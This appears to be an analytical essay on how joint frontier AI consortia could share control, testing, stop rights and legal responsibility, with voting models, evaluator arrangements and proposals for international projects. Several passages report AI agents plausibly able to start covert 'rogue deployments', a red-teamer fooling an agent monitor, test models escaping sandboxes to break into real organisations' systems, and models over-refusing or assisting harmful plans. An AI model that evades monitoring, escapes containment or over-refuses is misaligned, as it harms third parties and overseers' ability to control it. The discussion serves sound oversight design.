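| A, C, D | 75 | A, C, D |
| A, C, E | 70 | A, C, E |
| A, B, C, D | 95 | A |
| A, B, C, E | 90 | A |
| A, B, D, E | 85 | A, B |
| A, C, D, E | 80 | A, C |
| A, B, C, D, E | 100 | A |

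A now casts 11 of the 21 decisive votes (about 52%), B five (about 24%), C three (about 14%), and D and E one each (about 5% each).

The higher threshold helps B and C, but A can still block any proposal. A mainly loses its choice of allies, because it can no longer reach a majority by making a deal with whichever partner asks for least, as it could when 51 votes were enough. To reach 67, it needs either B alone or C plus one of the two smallest partners, D and E. B and C can also now block A's proposals by voting together. D and E gain almost nothing, so a supermajority is a poor way to protect the smallest members from the largest one.

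The index treats every combination of partners as equally likely, but real partners have allies and rivals. If B always sides with A, the 67-vote rule restrains A very little. The index also covers only decisions the partners vote on. If A owns the computers, it keeps its residual rights over them regardless of the vote.

### When one turn could decide everything

Rotation gives every partner a period of control without weighting votes. Davis and Eisenhardt's evidence for it came from projects such as networking software, where one turn in charge was unlikely to settle which company would lead the industry. If one turn leading a frontier AI project could settle that, the partner in charge might prefer to take the model and leave the consortium.

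A simple model shows when leaving becomes tempting. Let *G* be the one-off gain from leaving now. Let *V* be how much better off the partner would be in each later phase if it stayed than if it worked alone. The continuation factor *d*, between 0 and 1, combines the chance that the project reaches its next phase with the partner's preference for rewards now. The next phase is then worth *Vd* today, the one after it *Vd*², and so on, which adds up to *Vd*/(1 − *d*). Staying pays if

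*G* ≤ *Vd*/(1 − *d*)

If *V* is 10, the partner will turn down a gain from leaving of up to 90 when *d* is 0.9, but only up to 10 when *d* is 0.5. Partners who doubt that the project will last are therefore much easier to tempt away, even if each phase is just as valuable.

The model assumes that a partner that leaves can never return and faces no other penalty, that *V* and *d* stay constant, and that the partner knows *G* and cares only about its own payoff. It also assumes that nobody knows which phase will be the last, which matters a lot. If the partners knew that exactly three phases were still to come, with *d* at 0.9, the limit would drop from 90 to about 24. In a known final phase it would be zero, so the leader would leave for any gain. The other partners can predict this, which makes staying less valuable to them, and cooperation may collapse well before the end.

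High stakes tend to worsen both sides of the inequality. If *G* starts at 20 and *d* at 0.9, a research breakthrough that raises *G* to 60 still leaves it below the limit of 90. But if the breakthrough also makes partners suspect that the next model will settle the competition, *d* might fall to 0.8. The limit would then be 40, and leaving would become the better choice, though neither change alone would have been enough to make it so.

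Rotation can fail even if every partner stays. A leader that expects its successor to take the model has reason to delay the handover, and partners further back in the queue may stop contributing because they doubt their turn will come. The leader can also threaten to leave unless it gets better terms. In Hart's example of a similar threat, a borrower owes $80 on assets that the lender could sell for only $60. Even if she can pay in full, she may refuse and bargain the debt down to about $60.

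Under consensus, any member with a copy of the model could still be tempted to leave with it. But rotation gives one partner at a time both close access to the model and control over how it's handled, so a consortium that rotates leadership needs stronger protection against members leaving.

### Which remedies would help?

A vote cap is the simplest way to limit a large contributor. If the five partners cap A at 30 votes and leave the others unchanged, a majority needs 41 of the 80 votes. A's share of the power falls to 44%, while B and C have 20% each, D has 12% and E has 4%. More importantly, A loses its veto, because B, C and D can pass a proposal with their 45 votes.

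A might reasonably object that partners who supplied 45% of the resources can direct A's 50%. If A responds by contributing less, all the partners are worse off. Caps therefore seem better suited to decisions about membership or publication than to the use of A's computers. Caps also fail if the same interest can hold two memberships, as in the Tapestry example.

Staged access is meant to reduce *G* instead. A leader might run experiments on the shared model through a secure system without being able to copy the weights, and see only the data its own phase requires. If this reduced *G*, the amount the leader could take, from 60 to 20, it would again be better off staying, even with *d* at 0.8. However, a leader with limited access may be unable to trace a fault, and whoever runs the secure system gains real authority. Partners can also stage their contributions, for example by releasing compute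 after each milestone, so that nobody has much at risk at once.

Control can change with events as well as with phases. Hart cites work by Kaplan and Strömberg on venture capital contracts, which often give the investor more control if a start-up's measured performance falls below an agreed level. A consortium could similarly shift control when a model reaches a certain score on a test for dangerous abilities. This would work only if the partner about to lose control can't influence the score.

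Exit terms make leaving more expensive. If each partner pays a deposit *P* that it loses by leaving early, staying is worthwhile as long as *G* is no greater than *Vd*/(1 − *d*) + *P*. If the gain from leaving is 60 and the limit without a deposit is 40, a deposit of 25 would be enough. But a deposit that a university could afford would make little difference to a company that expects to dominate the industry. The partners could instead ban anyone who leaves from doing competing research, but a venture can lose its antitrust protection if it restricts its members' outside research.

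Partners also leave for reasons other than bad faith. Lilly extended its project with Repligen in 1995 and cancelled it three months later because its priorities had changed. A consortium agreement should therefore cover what happens to unfinished work as well as the penalties for bad faith.

Lerner and Malmendier (2008), in *Contractibility and the Design of Research Agreements*, studied exit terms in 580 biotechnology agreements. They were concerned that a research company might spend its partner's money on its own projects, much as an AI laboratory might use pooled compute to improve its commercial model. If the contract can't specify the research precisely, they argue, the financing company should be able to end the agreement at any time and take broad rights to the results, including side discoveries. The threat of termination deters the research company from diverting money. Requiring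 a payment on termination keeps the financing company from ending the agreement just to get the results.

They found such terms more often when the partners had not yet identified a specific drug candidate, as their theory predicts. This shows which contracts companies write, but not whether the terms prevented diversion. Their model also assumes that the financing company can't make full use of the side discoveries. A rival AI laboratory probably could, so it would be more tempted to end the project opportunistically, and the payment would have to be larger.

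Sharing custody of the results would make it harder for one partner to leave with them. Five partners could encrypt the stored weights so that unlocking them requires keys from any three. No single leader could open the stored copy, and the other partners could still open it if two lost their keys or refused to cooperate. But somebody has to unlock the weights to train the model, and whoever operates the machines might copy them then.

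The opposite approach is to give every partner its own copy. A departing leader would then have a smaller advantage, because the others could continue without it. But thieves could steal the model from any of five places, and each partner could misuse it without the others' approval. Shared keys look safer for a model with dangerous abilities, provided the partners can secure the machines that run it.

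None of these remedies protects the public from a risk that all the partners are willing to take. People outside the consortium need some power over its decisions for that, and an ordinary seat would give them very little. If they joined the original five partners with 5 votes, and a majority of the 105 votes decided, they would have 5% of the power on the Banzhaf index. A would have 75% and could almost always find another ally.

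It would be more useful to give outside representatives a veto over a short list of dangerous decisions, or the right to stop work, along with access to the evidence and money to hire their own experts. The veto should cover changes to the list as well as new proposals, because otherwise the partners could vote to shorten it.

Choosing the representatives is difficult too. If the partners choose them, they will probably pick people who rarely object. A government could appoint them, but the government would mainly represent its own citizens and might want the project to succeed for military or economic reasons. Representatives may also be too cautious if the public will blame them for an accident but never for a missed discovery. Limiting their veto to severe risks would reduce that problem, though someone would still have to judge which risks are severe.

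## Who must test a jointly built system, and who can stop it?

A right to stop dangerous work is useful only if whoever holds it learns of the danger in time. The partners therefore need to agree on who tests the system, who sees the results, who fixes the problems they reveal and who can stop the work. The lead research partner will do some of this, but there are good reasons for someone else to make the final judgement.

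### Why the leader shouldn't judge its own work

A partner that steers a project has usually argued for its method and spent months on it. When a safety test goes badly, either the model is dangerous or the test is faulty, and the leader has a strong incentive to look hard for faults in the test, which it can do sincerely. Fama and Jensen hypothesise that organisations separate deciding from checking when the people in charge don't bear most of the consequences. This seems to apply strongly here because most victims of an accident might be outside the consortium.

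Rotation also suits research leadership better than testing. It seemed to help research partly because each new leader pushed the work in a new direction. If a tester changed direction every six months, nobody could compare March's scores with September's. A consortium can rotate its research leadership and still keep one tester throughout.

The main objection is that a separate safety group may have no influence. Morrison, Mourby and colleagues (2020) draw on their experience of European life-science projects in *Governance of research consortia* and warn that leaders can lose sight of ethical and legal questions when a dedicated group handles them. They also describe how a consortium can set up a committee to control access to data, with a published policy, and then find that the contract already lets each partner refuse access to whatever it generated. The researchers often had little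 part in negotiating that contract.

A safety group would be in the same position if the contract gave laboratory A unrestricted control of its own computers. So the partners should write the tester's powers into the original agreement. The leader still has to run tests every day and repair the model, but somebody else should decide whether the result is good enough. That decision is the only one the partners should take away from the leader.

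### From the training plan to release

In the earlier example, laboratory A trains the model on its own computers, laboratory B supplies data, laboratory C specialises in safety testing and a small non-profit administers the project. They might divide the duties like this.

| Stage | Who tests | Who hears the result | Who fixes problems | Who can stop the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | C chooses the tests and sets the limits | All three laboratories | A revises the plan | Any laboratory, by refusing to start |
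| Training | A, at agreed intervals; C repeats some tests | C and the administrator, within a day | A, or B if the data is at fault | C; A or B for up to three days |
| Finished model | C and an outside tester | All three and the administrator, unedited | A, with C retesting | C |
| Release | The outside tester checks the final version | All three, and regulators where the law requires it | A | Any laboratory |
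| After release | A monitors use; C investigates incidents | All three, regulators and affected users | A, from money set aside in advance | C can suspend the service |

C sets the limits before training because it's much harder to agree on them once a model has failed. For example, the plan might require the run to stop if the model completes more than a fifth of a set of hacking tasks.

During training, A has to run most of the tests because it operates the machines. C can check A's honesty by secretly choosing one test in five to repeat. If A misreports two results, C has a 36% chance of catching at least one, and if A misreports five, the chance is 67%.

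Testing only the finished model would catch some dangers too late. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that some evaluators argue a review at the end of development can miss behaviour that appears during training or while a company uses the model internally. A might well use an unfinished model to write code for the next one, and a release decision would not cover that use.

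Every repair also produces a different model. If A retrains the model to refuse hacking requests, C has to repeat every test, including those the old version passed, because the repair may have changed something else. The outside tester then needs to confirm that the version going to customers is the one that passed.

C's right to stop a run has little force if A's engineers can choose whether to cooperate. The contract could require A to save the model and halt the run within an hour of C's instruction, and the partners could practise this early on, when an interruption would cause little disruption. C would also need to read the training logs, or A would still control the run in practice.

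The duties in the last row may continue after the consortium ends. Morrison and colleagues found that consortia on fixed-term contracts struggle with such obligations, so the table includes money set aside for them. If the partners publish the weights, nobody can suspend the model, so publishing weights should face a stricter rule than offering the model through a service that A can switch off.

### One optimist is enough

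Someone also has to decide how many partners must approve a release. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show that when any member of a group can take an action that affects all the others, and each acts on its own judgement, the action will be taken more often than is optimal, even if every member cares only about the common good. They call this the unilateralist's curse.

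This is because the decision falls to whoever is most optimistic. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) begins with the similar "winner's curse" at auctions, where the winning bidder may have overpaid, since everyone else valued the item less. If five partners estimate a system's safety without bias, and their errors follow a bell curve, the highest estimate will on average be about 1.2 standard deviations too high.

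Suppose each of five partners independently has a 10% chance of judging an unsafe system safe, and the same chance of judging a safe system unsafe. The table gives the chance that the consortium makes each mistake, depending on how many partners must approve.

| Approvals needed | Chance of releasing an unsafe system | Chance of blocking a safe system |
|---|---|---|
| One | 41% | 0.001% |
| Two | 8% | 0.05% |
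| Three | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Four | 0.05% | 8% |
| Five | 0.001% | 41% |

Suppose five partners each have an independent 90% chance of correctly judging an unsafe system. If any one partner can release it, all five must judge correctly to prevent its release, so the chance of release is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. If all five must approve, it is released only if all five are wrong, and the chance is 0.1⁵, or 0.001%.

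Who holds the weights can matter more than the rule in the contract. If each partner has a complete copy, the first row applies in practice, whatever they agreed. If any three of the five keys unlock the stored model, the third row applies. Requiring all five keys would enforce unanimity, but one lost key would leave everyone without a model.

### What a veto costs

Requiring unanimous approval blocks 41% of safe systems in this example. Some of them might be valuable, such as a model that finds security flaws in hospital software, so the partners have to weigh the harm of blocking safe systems against the harm of allowing unsafe ones.

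If one system in twenty is unsafe, the best rule depends on how much more damage a wrong release does than a wrong refusal. Requiring three of the five approvals is best if a wrong release does about 2 to 170 times as much damage. Requiring four is best up to a ratio of about 14,000, and requiring all five makes sense only above that. Unanimity is clearly excessive for an ordinary product. The ratio could exceed 14,000 for a model that could help someone start an epidemic, though four approvals already remove most of the risk.

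This probably overstates the harm of a veto, because partners can retest a blocked system and release it later. It also assumes that partners use their vetoes honestly, but one with a competing product might block a safe system to protect its sales. The consortium could ask for written reasons and let a veto lapse after, say, 60 days unless an outside tester supports it.

Bostrom and his co-authors propose a "principle of conformity", which would discourage people from acting alone. An online reply, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, notes that they concede the historical record doesn't support it. This is a fair objection for research in general, because a scientist who publishes an unpopular result may be right, and others can correct her if she's wrong. I think it applies much less to releasing a model's weights, which nobody can recall.

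Stopping a run needs a different rule from approving a release. A three-day pause loses some computing time, whereas a missed danger could do permanent harm, so it makes sense to let any partner pause the work. If each of five partners wrongly calls for a pause at 2% of checkpoints, about 10% of checkpoints will have a needless pause, which is annoying but bearable if the pauses are short. Longer pauses should need support from C or a second partner, because otherwise one anxious or hostile member could end the project.

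### When everyone misses the same flaw

The figure of 0.001% is far too good to be true, because the partners' mistakes are unlikely to be independent.

Suppose each partner still has a 10% chance of missing the danger, but half of that comes from a test they all share. The shared test fails 5% of the time, and when it does, all five partners miss the danger. Even if release requires unanimity, the chance of releasing an unsafe system is then 5%, about 5,000 times higher than before. Adding a sixth partner that uses the same test would barely change this. Adding an outsider that uses different methods and misses the danger 10% of the time would reduce it to 0.5%.

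Shared pressure has much the same effect as a shared test. If the consortium has promised its funders a model by December, or a rival has just released a better one, all five partners have a reason to interpret an ambiguous result favorably. They may also defer to one another. If the other four partners know that C has approved the model, they may stop checking it themselves, and their approvals would then add nothing to C's.

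### Rivals testing each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own internal safety tests on the other's models to look for problems the other might have missed. Both published their findings on 27 August. Each company chose which tests to run, so neither could steer the other towards easy ones.

The company under test still controlled access. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* that each company tested the other's public models through the ordinary developer service, and that both relaxed some safety filters that would have interfered with the tests. Anthropic left out tests that needed a model's private reasoning, as well as o3-pro, an OpenAI model that didn't work with Anthropic's tools.

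Both companies published unfavorable findings about each other's models. Bowman and colleagues found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often cooperated with simulated users who asked for help with clearly harmful plans. OpenAI (2025) found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of questions in some tests of factual accuracy, and that it was easier to get around their safety training than o3's. The companies exchanged results before publication to avoid misunderstandings, which gave each a chance to object, but each published its own report.

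Even so, the tests were less independent than they look. Anthropic used one version of Claude to question the models and another to score the answers, so both could have missed a weakness that Claude doesn't recognise. OpenAI built one set of tests from prompts that people had found while attacking particular models, then tried them on Claude. That can show whether Claude shares those models' weaknesses, but is unlikely to reveal weaknesses that only Claude has.

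The exercise also gave neither company any say over the other's releases, and OpenAI had launched GPT-5 by the time the findings appeared. Mezha's *OpenAI та Anthropic провели взаємну оцінку безпеки своїх моделей ШІ* reports that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to its tools earlier that month over a suspected breach of its terms. Partners who want to keep testing each other should put access in a contract, so that a dispute doesn't end it.

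### One tester for four developers

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, ran a more ambitious pilot in early 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information, such as how they used those models internally. METR relied mainly on its own benchmarks and open-ended challenges, and companies privately told it about incidents. Its law firm, Neal & Leroy, says the pilot produced a private report for each company and a public report on the industry.

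According to the summary in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but they couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation. Tests at release would not have covered this danger, because it came from models used inside the laboratories.

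A METR researcher also spent weeks inside Anthropic, acting as a misbehaving model. With modest effort, the researcher disabled or fooled the software Anthropic uses to monitor its agents. But the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes, and METR concluded that current models, whose reasoning companies can read, would find it very hard to evade the monitors. An outsider with access only to the public service could not have run this experiment.

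For a consortium, the pilot suggests that rivals will show one trusted tester things they would never show each other. Combining the public findings in one report also makes it easier for companies to take part, since readers may not know whose model did what. But customers can't use such a report to avoid the worst company. METR is also a single organisation, so if all four developers relied on it, they would share its blind spots.

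### Governments testing together

Government institutes have divided testing among themselves. Their network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, had ten members in July 2026, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the EU, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute.

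In the network's third joint exercise, published in July 2025, members tested AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cybersecurity. According to *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), Singapore ran the fraud and leakage tests, mostly with tasks from public collections, and Kenya wrote ten new tasks. Members translated the tasks into eight languages, and people in each country checked the scores that AI judges had given in their own language. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

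This is a fairly good example of split control. Kenya could judge an agent's Kiswahili, which Singapore couldn't easily have done, without running the whole experiment. According to NIST, members also tested one model with two software platforms in the network's first pilot, which helps reveal errors caused by the tools.

But the institutes were studying how to test, and they didn't name the models used in the fraud and leakage tests, so nobody could use the findings to stop a release or even to warn people about a particular product. A consortium could divide the work the same way, but it would also need to make someone responsible for acting on a bad result.

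### When the test itself does the damage

Tests can also harm third parties. In 2026, AI models got into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests run with Irregular, an outside testing firm. The tests were supposed to stay inside a controlled environment.

Responsibility is hard to assign in a case like this because each side controls part of the risk. The developer supplies the model, often with some safeguards switched off so that the test can measure its capabilities. The testing firm may build the environment. Each can easily assume that the other has checked whether the model can reach the internet, in which case nobody checks. If both check independently and each misses an open connection 10% of the time, they will both miss it 1% of the time.

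A sensible contract would make the tester responsible for the test environment and the developer responsible for confirming that it's sealed before turning off any safeguards. Both should watch the test as it runs, and either should be able to end it without the other's permission. They also need to decide in advance who tells the victims of a break-in, because otherwise the company that discovers it may wait for its partner's lawyers before telling them.

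They could also make the test less realistic. In the institutes' fraud and leakage tests, the agents used simulated tools that did not actually send money or read files. Seah and colleagues accept that this limits realism but say it helped avoid unexpected real-world effects. That seems a good trade-off for a first test of a new model.

Hiring a tester probably won't protect a developer from blame. In a separate incident, OpenAI's agents left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the AI company that coordinated BigScience. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and its attorney general called the break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If a consortium had built the model, the state would have had several possible defendants, each able to blame the others.

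### Who is the developer in law?

The law mostly assumes that a model has one developer. The EU's AI Act places its duties on the "provider", meaning whoever develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name or trademark. Providers of the most capable models must test them (including by attacking them), reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

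Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, a consortium's coordinator is usually the provider, although in some cases the consortium itself may be. Charles University coordinates OpenEuroLLM, so it might be legally responsible for models that 20 partners helped to build. A coordinator that mainly collects reports would have duties it can't perform without other members' engineers.

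A partner that adapts a shared model can also become a provider, and the guidelines set the threshold at about one third of the computing power used to train the original. Most of Project Tapestry's partners would probably stay below that when they make their local versions. The Act also exempts models that organisations develop and use solely for scientific research, so a consortium that never releases its model may have few duties under the Act, even if the training run is dangerous.

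California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, covers anyone who trains or starts training a model above a very high computing threshold. The heaviest duties apply to developers whose annual revenue, combined with that of any companies they control or are controlled by, exceeds $500 million. These developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state. They must also disclose how much they involved outside evaluators, but they don't have to use any. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar.

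If laboratory A trains a joint model on its own machines, it is clearly a developer under the California law. It's less clear whether B and C "initiated" the training by voting for it. The revenue rule may also leave a gap. If five rich companies each own a fifth of a new company that trains the model, perhaps none of them controls it, and its own revenue could be close to zero. The new company might then avoid the heavier duties even though its owners could easily afford them. A court or regulator could disagree, but partners shouldn't wait for a ruling.

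The simplest precaution is to name one member as the responsible developer and give it the information and the right to stop the system that the role requires. A contract can settle who does the work and who pays if something goes wrong, but it can't remove another member's duties to the state.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Since autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to let outside testers work inside the companies. In September, Amodei promised that Anthropic would host independent evaluators as part of his call for slower development, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that OpenAI would do the same.

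On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving METR "employee-like access". Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly dispute without revealing the redacted material.

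Other evaluators get less access, and those in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers investigate a narrow question and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is in this tier and is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to the same kind of redactions as METR.

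In November, OpenAI announced its own pilot with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research is studying whether models secretly work against their developers' intentions, and METR is looking for dangerous behaviour that OpenAI's tests missed. Goodfire is examining models' inner workings during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Transluce is checking OpenAI's tests of finished models, starting with a six-week pilot.

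Apollo's terms at OpenAI are tighter than METR's at Anthropic. According to Infobae, Apollo can see training data, code and unfinished versions of models, but only for the models, periods and questions it has agreed with OpenAI. It may speak to employees OpenAI has authorised. Apollo can publish its own conclusions, but OpenAI can limit which supporting evidence Apollo makes public. OpenAI agreed not to withhold information merely because it was unfavourable.

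NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the employee-level access Altman promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that it falls short of the promise but welcomes the choice of partners and hopes the pilot will lead to something stronger. Both reactions seem reasonable. METR can choose what to investigate in one of its two OpenAI assessments, which is more freedom than outside testers usually get. But the restrictions on interviews matter, because an employee's offhand remark may be the only clue to an undocumented problem.

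Both companies still pick their own evaluators. According to Reuters, METR's rights at Anthropic cover access and publication. METR can warn the public about a model, but Anthropic decides whether to release it. The threat of publicity may strongly restrain a company that depends on its reputation for safety, but it would probably do less to restrain a consortium few people have heard of. A consortium's evaluator would therefore also need the right to stop the system.

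### The White House accord

The embedded evaluators are also relevant to a promise made to the American government. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and NDTV Profit's *Robust Internal Control* (2026) describes it as legally unenforceable.

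Anthropic mentioned the accord when it announced METR's access, and OpenAI presented its pilot as support for its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz thinks it plausible that OpenAI's pilot satisfies the accord, which suggests that the accord requires less than Altman had promised. An auditor can also do a narrower job than an embedded evaluator, such as confirming that a company followed its own safety procedures without checking whether those procedures would catch a dangerous model.

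The companies signed separately, so a model that two of them trained together might go unaudited. Each company could reasonably expect the other's auditor to examine it, and both auditors might treat it as outside their client's own work. The partners would need to appoint an auditor for the joint project and state in their contract what happens if that auditor objects.

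## Who would lead the joint frontier AI projects that have been proposed?

None of today's AI consortia gives its members joint control of a leading company's best model. Several researchers want governments to go much further and build advanced AI together, in some cases as the only project allowed to do so. They often name their proposals after a successful international organisation, but that leaves open who would be in charge.

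*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes four possible institutions. A Commission on Frontier AI would look for scientific consensus, and an Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards and perhaps check that countries follow them. A Frontier AI Collaborative would develop advanced systems, or buy access to them from companies, and spread the benefits. An AI Safety Project, the closest of the four to a research consortium, would bring leading researchers together to make AI more reliable and harder to misuse.

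*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a single international facility with a legal monopoly on advanced AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) proposes a mainly European institution that would compete with private companies. The most detailed plan for sharing control is the "Intelsat for AGI" in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought. Forethought describes the plan as work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong.

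| | AI Safety Project | MAGIC | CERN for AI | Intelsat for AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Governments, AI laboratories and civil society groups | Any country that signs the treaty | EU and nearby countries, Britain, Switzerland and Canada | Nine founding countries; others can buy in |
| Funding | Shared, but amounts not stated | Member states, but shares not stated | €30–35 billion over three years, from the EU, members and companies | Members invest in proportion to their equity |
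| Voting | Not stated | Not stated | Partly weighted by investment | Weighted by equity, with 52% for the US |
| Scientific leadership | Not stated | Not stated | An executive director and programme directors | One or more contracted companies |
| Access to results | Public safety findings; members share other innovations | Benefits for all signatories, after vetting | Most sensitive models for full members only | Project owns the models; members share profits |
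| Power to stop | Not stated | Project stops if safety is unproven, but nobody named to judge | States approve major scaling and release decisions | Kill switches for the founding countries |

### Projects without a decision rule

The AI Safety Project would depend on companies it doesn't control, because it would get its models through agreements with leading developers. Those developers might refuse because a visiting researcher could copy the weights or learn how to reproduce the model. Ho and colleagues suggest limiting access to what each kind of research requires. Researchers can develop many safety tests by using a model through an ordinary online service. Studying a model's inner workings requires the weights, but an older and less sensitive model may be enough.

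This makes cooperation easier, but it lets each company decide which models the project can study. The companies would therefore have real authority over much of the agenda, even if governments had all the votes. Ho and colleagues also worry that the project would draw safety researchers away from the laboratories where they are most useful. They suggest letting people hold posts in both places, which would give them the same divided loyalties as the engineers chip makers lent to SEMATECH.

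Ho and colleagues don't propose voting shares, which is reasonable in a survey of options. The same gap is more serious in the proposal for MAGIC, because MAGIC would be a monopoly whose decisions would bind everyone. Countries that signed the treaty would ban all other training runs above a computing limit, which Hausenloy and colleagues suggest setting at 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. They expect to lower the limit as more efficient methods reduce the computing developers need. Someone would have to decide when to lower it, and each reduction would make more outside research illegal.

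MAGIC would start with models about as capable as GPT-4 and build stronger ones only after proving the existing ones safe. If it couldn't, it would stop and wait for new evidence. Hausenloy and colleagues don't name anyone to judge the proof. *Taking control* (2023), which restates the plan, would let work proceed once "world leaders and AI experts" had determined that it was safe, but this doesn't settle who decides if the leaders and experts disagree.

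Hausenloy and colleagues suggest that the United States and China could champion the project. If both had to agree on important decisions, the treaty would have to specify whether work stops or continues when they disagree.

Most members would also know little about the research. Hausenloy and colleagues would open the moratorium and its benefits to many countries but, to protect secrets, restrict the most advanced work to a few vetted scientists. A small country might have a vote on whether a model was safe even though none of its own people had seen the evidence.

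### What "CERN for AI" takes from CERN

CERN gives every member state one vote. According to CERN's *Our Governance*, its Council approves the research programme, adopts the budget and makes most decisions by simple majority. Each state sends two delegates, one from its government and one to represent its scientists. The Council appoints a Director-General to run the laboratory, and a Scientific Policy Committee assists the Council. Individual experiments such as ATLAS elect their own leaders, so the states control the money but don't decide how to analyse the data.

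Under CERN's founding convention, each state also chooses which programmes to join, provided it takes part in at least one from the basic programme. This lets countries with different interests stay in the same organisation. The arrangement would be less useful for a project with one big training run, because a country that disliked the model would have nothing else to join.

Petropoulos and colleagues would change the voting rule. Each country would have one representative on the board, but votes could depend partly on investment, and major decisions would need a weighted supermajority. The European Commission might have a further seat to break ties. The board would consist only of political representatives. They argue that AI is already political, and that a board that only looked neutral would encourage governments to exert influence behind the scenes. That may be true, but CERN handles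 politics by having each government also send a delegate to represent its scientists.

The scientific management would be more like that of ARPA, an American agency known for funding risky research by giving programme directors a lot of freedom. An executive director would appoint and dismiss the other senior managers and could overrule them. Panels of outside experts would spend three months helping each programme director refine a plan, then recommend whether to approve it.

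Two independent boards would advise the politicians. One would audit whether the institution was keeping to its mission, and the other would audit safety and advise on building and releasing larger models. This follows Fama and Jensen's advice fairly well, because the managers propose and carry out the work, the states approve the biggest steps, and outsiders check. However, the boards' listed duties don't include halting a training run. The executive director could presumably halt one, but would have a lot to lose by stopping the institution's main project.

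Petropoulos and colleagues want the institution to agree in advance on extra checks that would take effect when a model reached certain capabilities. The member states could make the power to halt training one of those checks and give it to the safety board.

The institution would also share its results less openly than CERN does. Full members would pay substantially more than partial members and get voting rights and access to the more sensitive models, while partial members could use less sensitive research and products that run on the institution's own computers. CERN has levels of membership too, but its convention limits it to research "of a pure scientific and fundamental character", so much less of its work needs to be kept secret.

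The institution would cost €30–35 billion over three years, at least 800 times as much as OpenEuroLLM. The EU has since announced a smaller initiative called RAISE, for AI in science. The Centre for Future Generations, which published the CERN for AI plan, thinks a well-designed RAISE could become the plan's research hub. *The European Commission is playing with words*, an opinion article on the Science|Business website, argues that the Commission's initiatives fall far short of a real CERN for AI.

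The label "CERN for AI" also covers more than European plans. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage uses it for a development effort meant to make AI secure, safe and in the global interest. Its supporters may therefore disagree about who should belong to it and what it's for.

### How the United States led Intelsat

The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries founded Intelsat in 1964 to own and run a global satellite network. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AI Governance* (2025), votes depended on how much each member used the network, which the founders first estimated from international telephone traffic. Members invested in the network and paid to use it, so heavy users had more votes but also paid more. The United States began with about 60% of the votes, and the agreement guaranteed it would keep more than half.

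The United States still couldn't make the most important decisions alone. Fourteen kinds of decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5%. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so at least one European country had to agree. For budgets, contracts and launches, if members hadn't agreed after 60 days, the extra requirement fell to 8.5%. Europe could therefore delay these decisions but not block them if the other three allies sided with the United States. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

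The United States also supplied the manager, COMSAT, a private company that Congress had set up for the purpose. COMSAT ran the network and hired other companies to develop the technology. Telephone companies and other carriers held half of its shares, and the public held the rest. The American president appointed three of its 15 directors.

The allies accepted these terms partly because they were temporary. The 1964 agreement committed its members to negotiate a permanent one, which took effect in 1973. The permanent agreement capped the American vote at 40% and transferred management from COMSAT to Intelsat by 1979. It also created an assembly in which each country had one vote, alongside bodies with weighted votes.

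Forethought explains that the United States cared most about the early decisions, especially the type of satellite. It wanted satellites that stay above one point on the Earth, because poorer countries could use them with cheaper ground stations. Once Intelsat had built that system, influence mattered less. All the parties also expected America's technological lead to shrink, which made it easier to promise the allies more power later.

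### Would an Intelsat for AGI restrain Washington?

Forethought's proposal would give the United States 52% of the equity. Eight other founding members (Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) would share 15%. Another 10% would go to countries that avoided unauthorised large training runs and aggression against members. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23%.

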